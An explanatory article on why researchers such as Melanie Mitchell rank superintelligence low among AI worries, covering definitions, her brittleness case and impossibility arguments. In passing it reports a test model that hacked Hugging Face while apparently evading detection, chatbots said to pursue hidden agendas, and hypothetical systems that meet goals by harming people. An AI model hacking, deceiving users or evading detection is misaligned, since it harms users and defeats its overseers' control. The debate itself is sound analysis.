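# Expert skepticism about machine superintelligence: how far off researchers think it is and where they rank it among AI worries

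## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that in any ranking of near-term worries about artificial intelligence (AI), "superintelligence should be far down the list." Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* quotes the full paragraph. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems. She studies abstraction, analogy-making and visual recognition in AI, according to the institute's *Melanie Mitchell*. For her doctorate, she worked with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that makes analogies, according to the Computing Research Association's *Melanie Mitchell*.

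Many AI researchers share her judgement, but for different reasons. Some think a machine with the full range of human abilities is decades or centuries away. Some think nobody can build one at all. Others hardly care about the date because they think the harm AI already does should come first. Their opponents answer that a distant danger can still call for work now. A fair amount of this dispute is about what words mean, so this section defines the main terms first.

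### The terms

Mitchell takes her definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field." Those fields include dealing with other people and showing good judgment, as well as creative work in science. A program that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if it beats everyone alive. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but he doesn't consider them intellects, and they are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. An argument that machines will never have feelings therefore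 doesn't rule out superintelligence as he defines it.

Other definitions set a similar threshold. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, defines it in a petition as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks," according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026).

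A recent federal order uses the term in a different sense. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence." The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, at least until the president or Congress adopts another. A spam filter could count as "Super Intelligence" in a federal report. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI." The dispute over Mitchell's ranking does not concern superintelligence in this official sense.

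Human-level AI is a looser idea, meaning a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means the same. Surveys often leave both terms undefined, and the definitions they do give can vary a lot. Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, described one early survey in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). The researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence," meaning AI that could do the work of most professions at least as well as "a typical human." The research group AI Impacts later used the same phrase in its own surveys for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first definition sets a much lower bar, so a date forecast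 for one doesn't apply to the other.

Near-term worries are harms from AI that already exists or that people expect within a few years. Seth Baum (2016), a columnist for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed the automation of race and gender bias, excessive violence by military robots, and injuries from robots in medicine, factories and cars. The computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz (2015) gave a more technical list in *Rise of Concerns About AI*: programming errors, cyberattacks on AI systems, machines that follow an instruction too literally, botched handovers of control between a machine and its human operator, and the effect of automation on jobs and wages.

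Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Such an outcome is distinct from superintelligence, which is a kind of machine, and either could in principle come without the other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, has long predicted that AI will exceed human intelligence, but he also wrote an essay titled *Don't fear artificial intelligence*.

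Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. The standard example of failure is from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Mitchell quotes in her 2019 essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, adapted from her book. A superintelligent climate-control system is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and concludes that the way to do it is to get rid of the people. Dietterich and Horvitz give a more everyday example, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. In both cases the system pursues the goal it was given in a way people didn't intend, which is why alignment is among the near-term worries as well as the distant ones.

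Brittleness and common sense also matter to Mitchell's own position. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail when its input differs too much from the examples it learned from. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that humans use without stating it.

### Three claims in one position

Mitchell's position contains three claims, and most of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one.

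- The distance claim: human-level AI is a long way off, or out of reach altogether.
- The ranking claim: superintelligence therefore belongs low on a list of worries about AI.
- The brittleness claim: the real danger is machines that are not intelligent enough for the work people hand to them.

Mitchell holds all three. In the essay, she puts generally intelligent AI "many decades, if not centuries" away. In the book, right after the ranking sentence, she says the real problem is the opposite of superintelligence and quotes the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who complains that computers are "too stupid and they've already taken over the world."

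But a person can hold any one of these without the other two. Muehlhauser, for example, held only the distance claim. He wrote in 2014 that he and Bostrom both expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted research on its risks to begin at once, because they thought the research and the international coordination would take several decades.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes the ranking claim on its own. It calls today's models very impressive and predicts that they will surpass human performance at many more tasks in the near future, so its case doesn't depend on AI being weak. It still argues that public debate should focus on real, present challenges rather than hypothetical extinction.

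The brittleness claim is the hardest to separate from the others. Dietterich and Horvitz point out that an autonomous system in charge of, say, a large part of the world's financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks." An engineer could agree with that and still expect human-level AI in ten years and fear it more than anything else. But she could not also accept Mitchell's stronger wording, that the unintelligent machine is *the* real problem, because it ranks that machine above human-level AI as a worry.

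Some people also hold two of the claims together. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years" and called such worry an immense waste of time. He thus held that the danger is distant and ranks low among worries, but he made no claim about brittleness, and he expected the limited robots of the coming decades to be useful tools. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (2014), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus placed the existential threat many decades off and saw a nearer danger in the power people were already giving to automated systems, but he granted that those raising the alarm had a point.

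The weak point in the ranking claim is the inference that superintelligence is far off and therefore deserves less worry than other AI problems. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport makes this inference in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He says he will worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody convinces him that cloning dinosaurs is close, and that in the meantime there are real problems to tackle. This reasoning is hard to fault for dinosaurs, since a paddock takes less time to build than a dinosaur takes to clone. His opponents dispute that preparing for superintelligence would likewise take less time than building it.

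A 2016 dispute shows how estimates of when superintelligence will arrive can be mistaken for rankings of it as a worry. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when it would arrive, and Russell answered that it would take more than 25 years. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and counted such answers as evidence that experts saw no threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Dafoe and Russell, replied that Russell did see a threat, and that by the same reasoning people should ignore catastrophic climate change.

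### Which list?

Mitchell's sentence also has two readings, and they need very different amounts of support.

On the narrow reading, the list contains only near-term worries. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is many decades away must then, by definition, put it at the bottom or leave it off. The ranking therefore settles very little, and Muehlhauser could have accepted it in 2014 without changing his views.

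On the broad reading, the list ranks what researchers, governments and funders should work on now. That ranking can't rest on distance alone. It also needs an argument about how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how long it would take to prepare. People most often leave out preparation time. Suppose human-level AI is certain to be forty years away. If making it safe takes five years of work, nobody needs to hurry, but if it takes thirty-five, the work has to start within five years. The size of the harm is also a reason to act soon. As a crude average, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths. Some skeptics reject this sort of arithmetic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, from October 2026, argues that the real objection is to how AI companies have framed the debate, not to anybody's probabilities.

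Mitchell's wording in the book favors the narrow reading. She writes of "near-term worries" and, in the same paragraph, of what is most worrisome "in the short term." In the essay, she goes further and makes a claim about priorities. She presents her opponents' argument that even a small probability of so large an event justifies preparing now, and answers that without more insight into the nature of intelligence, speculation about aligning a superintelligence cannot serve as a basis for AI policy. So it seems fair to hold her to the broad reading, although the famous sentence on its own makes a weaker claim.

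The narrow reading also stops working as people come to think superintelligence is near. It makes the ranking true by definition only for people who think superintelligence is far off, and by late 2026 some prominent people no longer thought so. CBS News reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Giella recounts that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was coming soon. If they are right, superintelligence is a near-term worry, and its place on the narrow list, as on the broad one, depends on arguments about its likelihood and harm.

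### How the dispute began

The modern argument dates from 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about why a superintelligent machine might end in catastrophe and why people should work on controlling it well in advance. The press took up the theme enthusiastically. That December, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted the physicist saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" and the entrepreneur Elon Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat." Computer scientists had already started to push back, and Brooks had told everyone to relax in November. Dietterich and Horvitz observed the next year that the alarm came mostly from outside computer science. They wanted research on loss of control to continue, even if the risk was very small and far in the future, but urged their colleagues to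 concentrate on the near-term list. *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, by the Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017), argued that worry about machines that are too smart distracts from the present threat of machines that are too dumb. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, called the jump from the machine learning of the day to superintelligence "more than fanciful." Some of these replies addressed the headlines more than the book. Brooks spent much of his essay on how far machines were from having intentions or malice, whereas Muehlhauser had described how a capable system could wipe people out without malice, as a side effect of using every available resource for some other goal.

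The alarm returned in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Prospect noted, with some exasperation, that his warnings were not new. The physicist Max Tegmark agreed that the idea was old, but told CBS News that machines were now closer to outsmarting people.

Mitchell thinks that human-level AI is far off and that brittle machines are the real problem. A more radical group holds that human-level machine intelligence cannot be built. Others treat AI as an ordinary, though perhaps powerful, technology whose present harms deserve attention first, regardless of when superintelligence might arrive. All of these groups disagree with people who rank superintelligence high among AI worries. Some of those people do so because they think it is near, while others, like Muehlhauser in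 2014, do so even though they think it is distant.

Three factual questions divide them. The first is when AI researchers expect human-level AI, which bears on the distance claim, and on the ranking claim only for those who accept the "therefore." The second is what researchers say worries them most. Their answers can show whether Mitchell's ranking is a common expert opinion, but not whether it is correct. The third is how the skeptics' predictions about the limits of AI have turned out. Brooks, for example, made a specific prediction that can be checked. He wrote in 2014 that with spectacular luck the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

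## Melanie Mitchell's case that human-level AI is far off and brittle machines are the real problem

Mitchell bases her estimate that human-level AI is "many decades, if not centuries" away on her view of what intelligence is, rather than on a trend line or calculation. She thinks people who expect a superintelligent machine soon misunderstand the human mind, and that a better understanding makes the machine look much harder to build. For the same reason, she expects that such a machine, if anyone ever builds one, would be less alien and less dangerous than Bostrom and Russell fear.

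### Why she thinks nobody can take intelligence apart

In her 2019 essay, Mitchell doubts that one machine could combine all the features she finds in Bostrom's and Russell's writing. Such a machine would be as general as a human mind and as fast, precise and programmable as a computer. It wouldn't sleep, and it would have no emotions or irrational biases. Like Russell's climate controller, it would also lack common sense.

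Mitchell argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are bound up with reasoning. It evolved largely to let people live in groups. Traits that look like defects may therefore help make people general thinkers rather than specialists with one brilliant skill. If so, an engineer who removed those traits would also lose the generality. She admits that she can't prove this. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, makes the point more cautiously, saying it would be hasty to treat human limits as quirks of one species because any generally intelligent system might need some of them.

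Mitchell expects a machine's goals to develop as people's do, along with the rest of its mind and through life in a society and a culture. She thinks nobody could simply insert them, and that by the time a machine had general intelligence, it would also have the values and social judgment that restrain how people pursue their goals. In *Existential risk from AI*, she told the podcast host Jeremie Harris (2021) that we already have a way to get an intelligent agent to absorb human values, which is raising children. She would wager that a machine can't reach human intelligence without some similar upbringing.

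To show how badly intuition can mislead, Mitchell borrows a question from Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: will a thinking computer be able to add fast? Hofstadter answered "perhaps not," even though the answer seems obviously to be yes. Human neurons constantly perform complex calculations, but people can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. The level of the mind that handles symbols has no access to the neurons beneath it, which Hofstadter thought was lucky because access would overwhelm it. A thinking program might likewise have no access to the chips it runs on.

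The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fits Hofstadter's claim well. It ran on chips built for fast arithmetic, yet, as Harris mentioned to Mitchell, it could add three-digit numbers but failed on longer ones. But a person who can't add fast can use a calculator, and so can a program, without the delay of pressing buttons. So the barrier Hofstadter described seems real, but it is weak evidence that a thinking machine would have to work at human speed.

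People who worry about superintelligence agree with Mitchell about goals. They think much of the danger arises because nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into a capable machine. Engineers train the system, goals of some kind form during training, and no one can reliably check what they are. Mitchell is criticizing a view that Russell himself expressed when he wrote of what happens "if we insert the wrong objective into the machine." Her criticism works against that wording, but it doesn't address the worry about goals that nobody chose.

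Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Mitchell told Harris that she doesn't believe this at all. She argued that people probably became intelligent by modeling one another, so a mind that didn't understand other people's aims couldn't be generally intelligent. But a mind can understand an aim without sharing it, as a swindler understands what his victim wants.

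Harris pressed her on this with the example of Hitler, who had parents and was presumably bright. Mitchell answered that even a sociopath has emotions and grew up among people, but granted that such people can do great damage. When Harris asked whether a superintelligence that people had raised badly could threaten humanity's existence, she said it was possible but that she saw it as a very distant risk. Her reassurance at that point rests on the risk being distant rather than on her argument about integrated minds.

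### The four fallacies

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, tries to explain why experts keep underestimating the difficulty of AI. She starts with failed predictions. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and more recently several car companies promised self-driving cars for 2020. Periods of enthusiasm alternated with "AI winters," when funding and jobs became scarce. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She traces the optimism to four mistakes.

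The first mistake is to think that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on one task is a step toward general intelligence. Admirers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, called it the first step of an AI revolution. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this kind of claim to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

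Mitchell also disputes the belief that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the board game Go as one of the most challenging domains. Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking. Mitchell draws her explanation from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human perception and movement evolved over a billion years, and people are so good at them that they don't notice the work involved, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top of these older abilities.

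The AI researcher Drew McDermott named the third mistake, the "wishful mnemonic," in 1976. A programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. Mitchell thinks researchers make the same mistake when they name tests, as with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. When programs beat the human score on tests of this kind, news outlets ran headlines about computers getting better than humans at reading. But the programs had mastered only a very limited version of the skill in the test's name, and on many such tests a program can score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

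The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. Her example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 judgment that, with the right software, a million billion calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. She objects that this leaves out the body, and cites research on embodied cognition, which suggests that people build many of their abstract concepts out of bodily ones and that the brain systems used for thought are closely tied to those used for sensing and moving. The example is a little unfair to Carlsmith, who added that the software might be very hard to create, which concedes much of her point.

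All this is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon, but a much weaker reason to forecast confidently that it will arrive late. If nobody understands intelligence well enough to say how far away human-level AI is, it could be ten years off or two centuries off, and Mitchell is not obviously better placed than Simon was to say which.

According to Harris, Mitchell also believes that people won't be able to make genuinely intelligent systems without a sound understanding of intelligence. If so, today's ignorance is an obstacle to building them, not just a source of bad forecasts. But people often build things before they can explain them, and evolution produced human minds with no understanding at all. Mitchell's own comparison of AI with alchemy supports this objection. She quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who wrote in 1977 that AI researchers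 were pouring things together to see what happened, and that the alchemists' practical experience had supplied the data from which others later developed chemistry.

In 2025 Mitchell made a remark that helps her opponents even more. In a conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she observed that people, including the engineers who made ChatGPT, built and trained today's AI without understanding how it works. She can still answer that ChatGPT isn't generally intelligent, but then the dispute is about what training can produce, and the lack of a theory doesn't settle that.

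### Common sense and the Cyc project

Mitchell argues that the main thing machines lack is common sense. Etzioni called it the dark matter of artificial intelligence because its effects are everywhere but it is hard to define. Mitchell says it begins with the basic knowledge that infants have about space, time, causes, objects and other people. It also requires the ability to abstract from a particular case to a general concept, and to see how a new situation resembles an old one. She adds that machines need the human version of this knowledge to work alongside humans.

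The best-known attempt to supply common sense by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. He planned to write down what everybody knows but nobody bothers to say, one statement at a time, in a logical language that a program can reason with. Suppose a program has the information that Anna was in Paris at noon, and somebody asks whether she could have been at Ben's table in Chicago at that moment. A six-year-old could answer easily, but the program also needs a rule that a person can't be in two places at once and the fact that a table in Chicago is not in Paris. If either is missing, it can't derive the answer.

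Commonsense knowledge includes an endless number of statements, and most of them have exceptions. Lenat's team entered millions of them into Cyc over several decades, but the system never came close to a child's general grasp of everyday life.

Mitchell's account of expert systems helps to explain why. In the 1980s many companies put their hopes in these programs, which applied rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" would interview, say, a doctor who diagnosed cancer, and turn the answers into rules. But much of what a professional knows is tacit, Mitchell told Narayanan, so the doctor can't recite it. The programs failed in situations the rules didn't cover. Cyc was an effort to write down the background knowledge that expert systems lacked, but that knowledge is the most tacit of all. Even a complete list would supply only half of what Mitchell means by common sense.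 The other half is using the knowledge to recognize a situation, predict what will happen next and decide what to do.

Language models get around much of the first half. Nobody has to type in the rule about being in two places at once, because the model picks up such regularities from a vast amount of text whose writers took them for granted. In 2021 Mitchell wrote that no one yet knew how to capture this kind of knowledge in machines. In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, she granted that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds, at least at the scale on which companies now train their models. This is a large concession, because she had treated common sense as the main barrier. Her remaining doubt is about the second half, whether the models can use what they have absorbed in situations unlike their training.

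### Blurry backgrounds

Mitchell warns that a machine without common sense can still do very well on a test. In her 2019 book, she describes a neural network that one of her graduate students, Will Landecker, trained to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. It performed well on new photographs, but Landecker found that it was responding largely to blurry backgrounds rather than to the animals. Photographers focus on the animal when they take a picture of one, which blurs the background, whereas landscape photographs are usually sharp throughout.

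Researchers call this shortcut learning. An ordinary accuracy test won't expose it, because the test photographs come from the same kind of source as the training photographs and have the same blur. Testers have to break the pattern on purpose, for instance with a sharp picture of a dog in a field. The Yale Review essay describes a network, reported in 2018, that was highly accurate at classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was also more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images but not beside benign ones.

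Mitchell worries that people will trust a machine because it scores well. Brittle machines fail in ways nobody expects, whereas people can mostly anticipate one another's failures, and societies have adapted to them. Her examples to Harris were self-driving cars that mistake a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian, or a truck lying on its side for the horizon. The better such a car does on ordinary days, the sooner its passengers stop watching the road. She was uneasy about autonomous weapons for the same reason. A committee that included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had recently reported on them, and she thought its members were much too optimistic about proving such weapons reliable.

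Because of such failures, she worries more about weak machines than about superintelligence. Her 2021 list of immediate risks also included fake text and video, racial and gender bias, surveillance, and the ways AI exposes cars and electrical grids to attack.

Her opponents can accept the whole list and still reject the ranking. They say that if a machine without common sense is dangerous, a far more capable one without common sense is more dangerous. Harris put a version of this to her, suggesting that Russell might not have meant his climate example so crudely. The real concern, he said, is that a powerful system will find solutions its makers never thought of, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Mitchell called this a good counter-argument and gave her own example. She doubted that the brilliant people who created Bitcoin to decentralize money had foreseen what mining it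 would do to the environment. She said a machine could do something similar, and that unintelligent machines already had in the stock market "flash crash".

This answer supports her case for near-term worries, because it shows how little intelligence a disaster requires. But it also weakens her essay's conclusion that there is no need to plan for a superintelligence without common sense, which she had treated as close to a contradiction. If a trading program with no common sense can crash a market, a much more capable program with the same gap could do much worse, whether or not it counts as "superintelligence."

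CBS News mentioned an incident in September 2026 that either side could cite as evidence. A model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and acted in ways that appeared designed to evade detection. CBS News said that superintelligence did not yet exist. Mitchell could describe the model as a limited machine with too much autonomy, while her opponents could answer that the autonomy was harmful only because the model was good at hacking.

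### Her position in 2025 and 2026

Mitchell argued against treating AI as an existential threat in the 2023 Munk Debate and has continued to resist talk of superintelligence. On September 15, 2025, she published *Magical Thinking on AI*, a response to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned that superintelligence was approaching and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* summarizes the dispute. Friedman relied on his friend Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and cited claims that AI had "taught itself" new languages and that chatbots had pursued hidden agendas. Mitchell replied that training data could explain such cases and that others had already debunked them. She also wanted regulation, but based on facts.

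Her reply works better for the languages than for the agendas. If a model can answer in Bengali because its training text included Bengali, the ability is neither mysterious nor alarming. Tracing a deceptive answer to the training text also explains it, but the user has still been deceived. Mitchell objects partly to the vocabulary. In March 2026 she told Benjamin Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that prominent people were describing AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians were believing them and making policy around it. McDermott made the same complaint about UNDERSTAND fifty years earlier.

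Mitchell also still writes about brittleness, now under the name "jagged intelligence." A system with jagged intelligence can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks just like it to a person. The Yale Review essay describes an experiment by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and the researchers added that five of them were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect the count. All the models did substantially worse on such variations. Those models are old by now, so the result is weak evidence of how well the newest ones would do. The method is still good, and Mitchell's own group has used similar variations in its experiments on abstraction.

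Mitchell wants AI researchers to learn this kind of testing from psychologists who study babies and animals. Her favorite cautionary tale, which she told in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), is about Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever he couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading people's faces. Mitchell also described a similar control, in which an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams could still do the task after researchers took the diagrams away.

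Jaggedness doesn't establish how far away superintelligence is, however. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem was fundamental. Sutskever more or less accepts her diagnosis, but he runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that is trying to build superintelligence.

She has changed her position on other points, most obviously the role of the body. In 2021 she listed "intelligence is all in the brain" among the fallacies. In 2026 she told Riley that she was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thought that having one makes learning more efficient. She also said that large language models don't "yet" have the kind of world models that people use to deal with novelty, which is a milder claim than saying they never will. The Yale Review essay still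 lists bodies, drives and caring about consequences among the reasons language alone may not be enough.

Newer AI systems have also led Mitchell to change her argument about transfer. Around 2021 she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz about a program that played an Atari game superbly until somebody moved the paddle up a few pixels, after which it had to relearn the game. Strogatz reminded her of this in the Quanta Magazine interview, recorded in July 2026. An AI model had recently solved the unit distance problem, an old question from the mathematician Paul Erdős, by joining two parts of mathematics in a way that people hadn't really tried. Mitchell called that creative, and said she no longer knew how to talk about transfer when companies have trained a model on "everything," since in some sense it has nothing left to transfer to. That is a fair point, but it makes the brittleness argument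 harder to test, because outsiders mostly can't find out what was in the training data and so can't tell which inputs differ from it.

Mitchell said she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could get AI this far. The remark counts against her old confidence about dates, and the Yale Review essay gives no date for human-level AI but criticizes other people's. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously outdo radiologists within five years and that nobody should train as one. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell thinks such forecasts go wrong because they measure AI on tasks, such as reading a scan, whereas a job involves seeing how tasks fit together and coping with the unexpected.

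The distinction between tasks and jobs is sound and explains the radiologists well, but it is about employment. A machine might be a poor replacement for a hospital doctor and still be very good at research. Mitchell thinks success in mathematics may turn out like Deep Blue's success at chess, which led to little elsewhere. Pure mathematics is hard for people, and she still holds that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. She presented this to Quanta Magazine as an open question. When Strogatz asked what she would do if she were starting out today, she mentioned her son, a doctoral student in machine learning who is nervous that AI will soon do all the research in the field and improve itself. She didn't know whether she would think the same in his place.

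Mitchell told Harris in 2021 that she would be very surprised if a machine passed a strict form of the Turing test, and that a pass would shift her belief about whether the system had some general intelligence. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a machine will pass a strict version by 2029, with expert judges who question it for hours.

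Mitchell's ranking of AI worries has changed less than the rest of her case. She told Riley that science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. In The Yale Review, she connects this with the choice of metaphor for AI. Some scholars see AI as a cultural technology, like the printing press or the library, which is the view she leans toward. They would regulate its uses much as governments regulate medical devices or cars. Others see AI as an agent that might go rogue and want stronger measures, such as limits on the computing power that companies may use for training.

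## Arguments that human-level machine intelligence cannot be built

Mitchell's argument suggests that human-level AI is distant but doesn't rule it out. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that it can't be built at all. If they are right, nobody needs to estimate dates or preparation times for superintelligence, because a machine that can't match people in general can't be much smarter than them in practically every field.

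### Dreyfus and the unstated background

In the early 1970s, most AI programs manipulated symbols according to rules that programmers had written. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that this approach could never produce human intelligence. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligent behavior depends on an unstated background of skills, habits and a sense of what matters in a situation.
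2. Nobody can turn that background into a complete set of facts and rules.
3. A digital computer can work only from explicit facts and rules.
4. So no digital computer can be as intelligent as a person.

The claim that rules can't capture the background rests on a regress. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that guests should be quiet when someone in the house is asleep. A guest who smells smoke should shout, so the programmer adds an exception for fires. But a smoking frying pan doesn't justify waking a baby, so the exception needs its own rule, which will have exceptions too. *Dreyfus*, an overview of his work on tacit knowledge, calls the regress vicious. People escape it because they eventually stop consulting rules and see what to do. The Cyc project, which tried to write down common sense, ran into roughly the difficulties Dreyfus would have expected.

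Dreyfus's argument is weaker against systems that learn from data, because "works only from explicit rules" can mean two things. Every program follows explicit instructions at some level, but in a neural network those instructions specify how to multiply numbers and how to adjust them after a mistake. They don't include a rule about whispering near a sleeping baby. Anything the network has learned about when to whisper is spread over a huge number of numerical settings that nobody wrote and that can't be read as a list of facts. So a computer can follow explicit rules for arithmetic without having any for how to behave, and Dreyfus's regress applies only to rules of the second kind.

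In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted the two approaches to AI and raised a new worry about networks. Any set of examples fits many different generalizations, and a network will seem intelligent to people only if it picks the ones they would pick. The brothers suspected that it might need a brain, a body and desires much like ours to do that. The network that learned to spot blurry backgrounds instead of animals is an example of this problem.

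Mitchell's prediction that a machine can learn only so much from data without living a human life is reasonable, but it no longer supports the claim that human-level machine intelligence can never be built. Language models have already learned more unstated background knowledge from text than Mitchell expected. If text turns out not to be enough, the argument doesn't rule out giving a machine a body and something like needs.

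### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

A mathematician and a philosopher have made a broader argument that also covers machines that learn. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), call human-level AI mathematically impossible. With one further premise that Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* spells out, their argument is:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
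2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run on a computer.
3. To build human-level AI, engineers would have to emulate that kind of system in software.
4. So computers can't have human-level intelligence.

In a review of the book, Simon (2023) writes that its argument depends on the claim that nobody can adequately model a complex system. The book defines a complex system as one that has interdependent parts, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, evolves, and has no stable set of possible states. The weather and all organisms are examples. If the claim is right, faster hardware wouldn't help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has.

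Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, state the technical core of this argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for a long time gives the same average as looking across all cases. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected holding after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a player who has won and lost equally often has 52 cents.

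A process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model, as with a gamble that anyone can work out on a pocket calculator. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say real complex systems are far harder to model because they lack the recurring patterns that make the gamble predictable. Training fits a learning program to past examples, and its success carries over reliably only if future examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition.

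But a program may still succeed without a guarantee of success. People also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. This describes the ability but doesn't explain why a program couldn't have it. They also predict that machines won't cope with text sequences absent from their training material. The AI solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, which Mitchell called creative, seems to be a counterexample, although they could answer that pure mathematics is not a complex system in their sense.

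Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against one popular argument for human-level AI, which relies on the universal approximation theorem. The theorem establishes that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as anyone likes. Enthusiasts infer that a big enough network can match human behavior. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find the right settings, that it covers only a fixed range of inputs, and that it assumes there is a stable function to match. These objections are correct, but they only show that the theorem doesn't prove the enthusiasts' conclusion, not that the conclusion is false.

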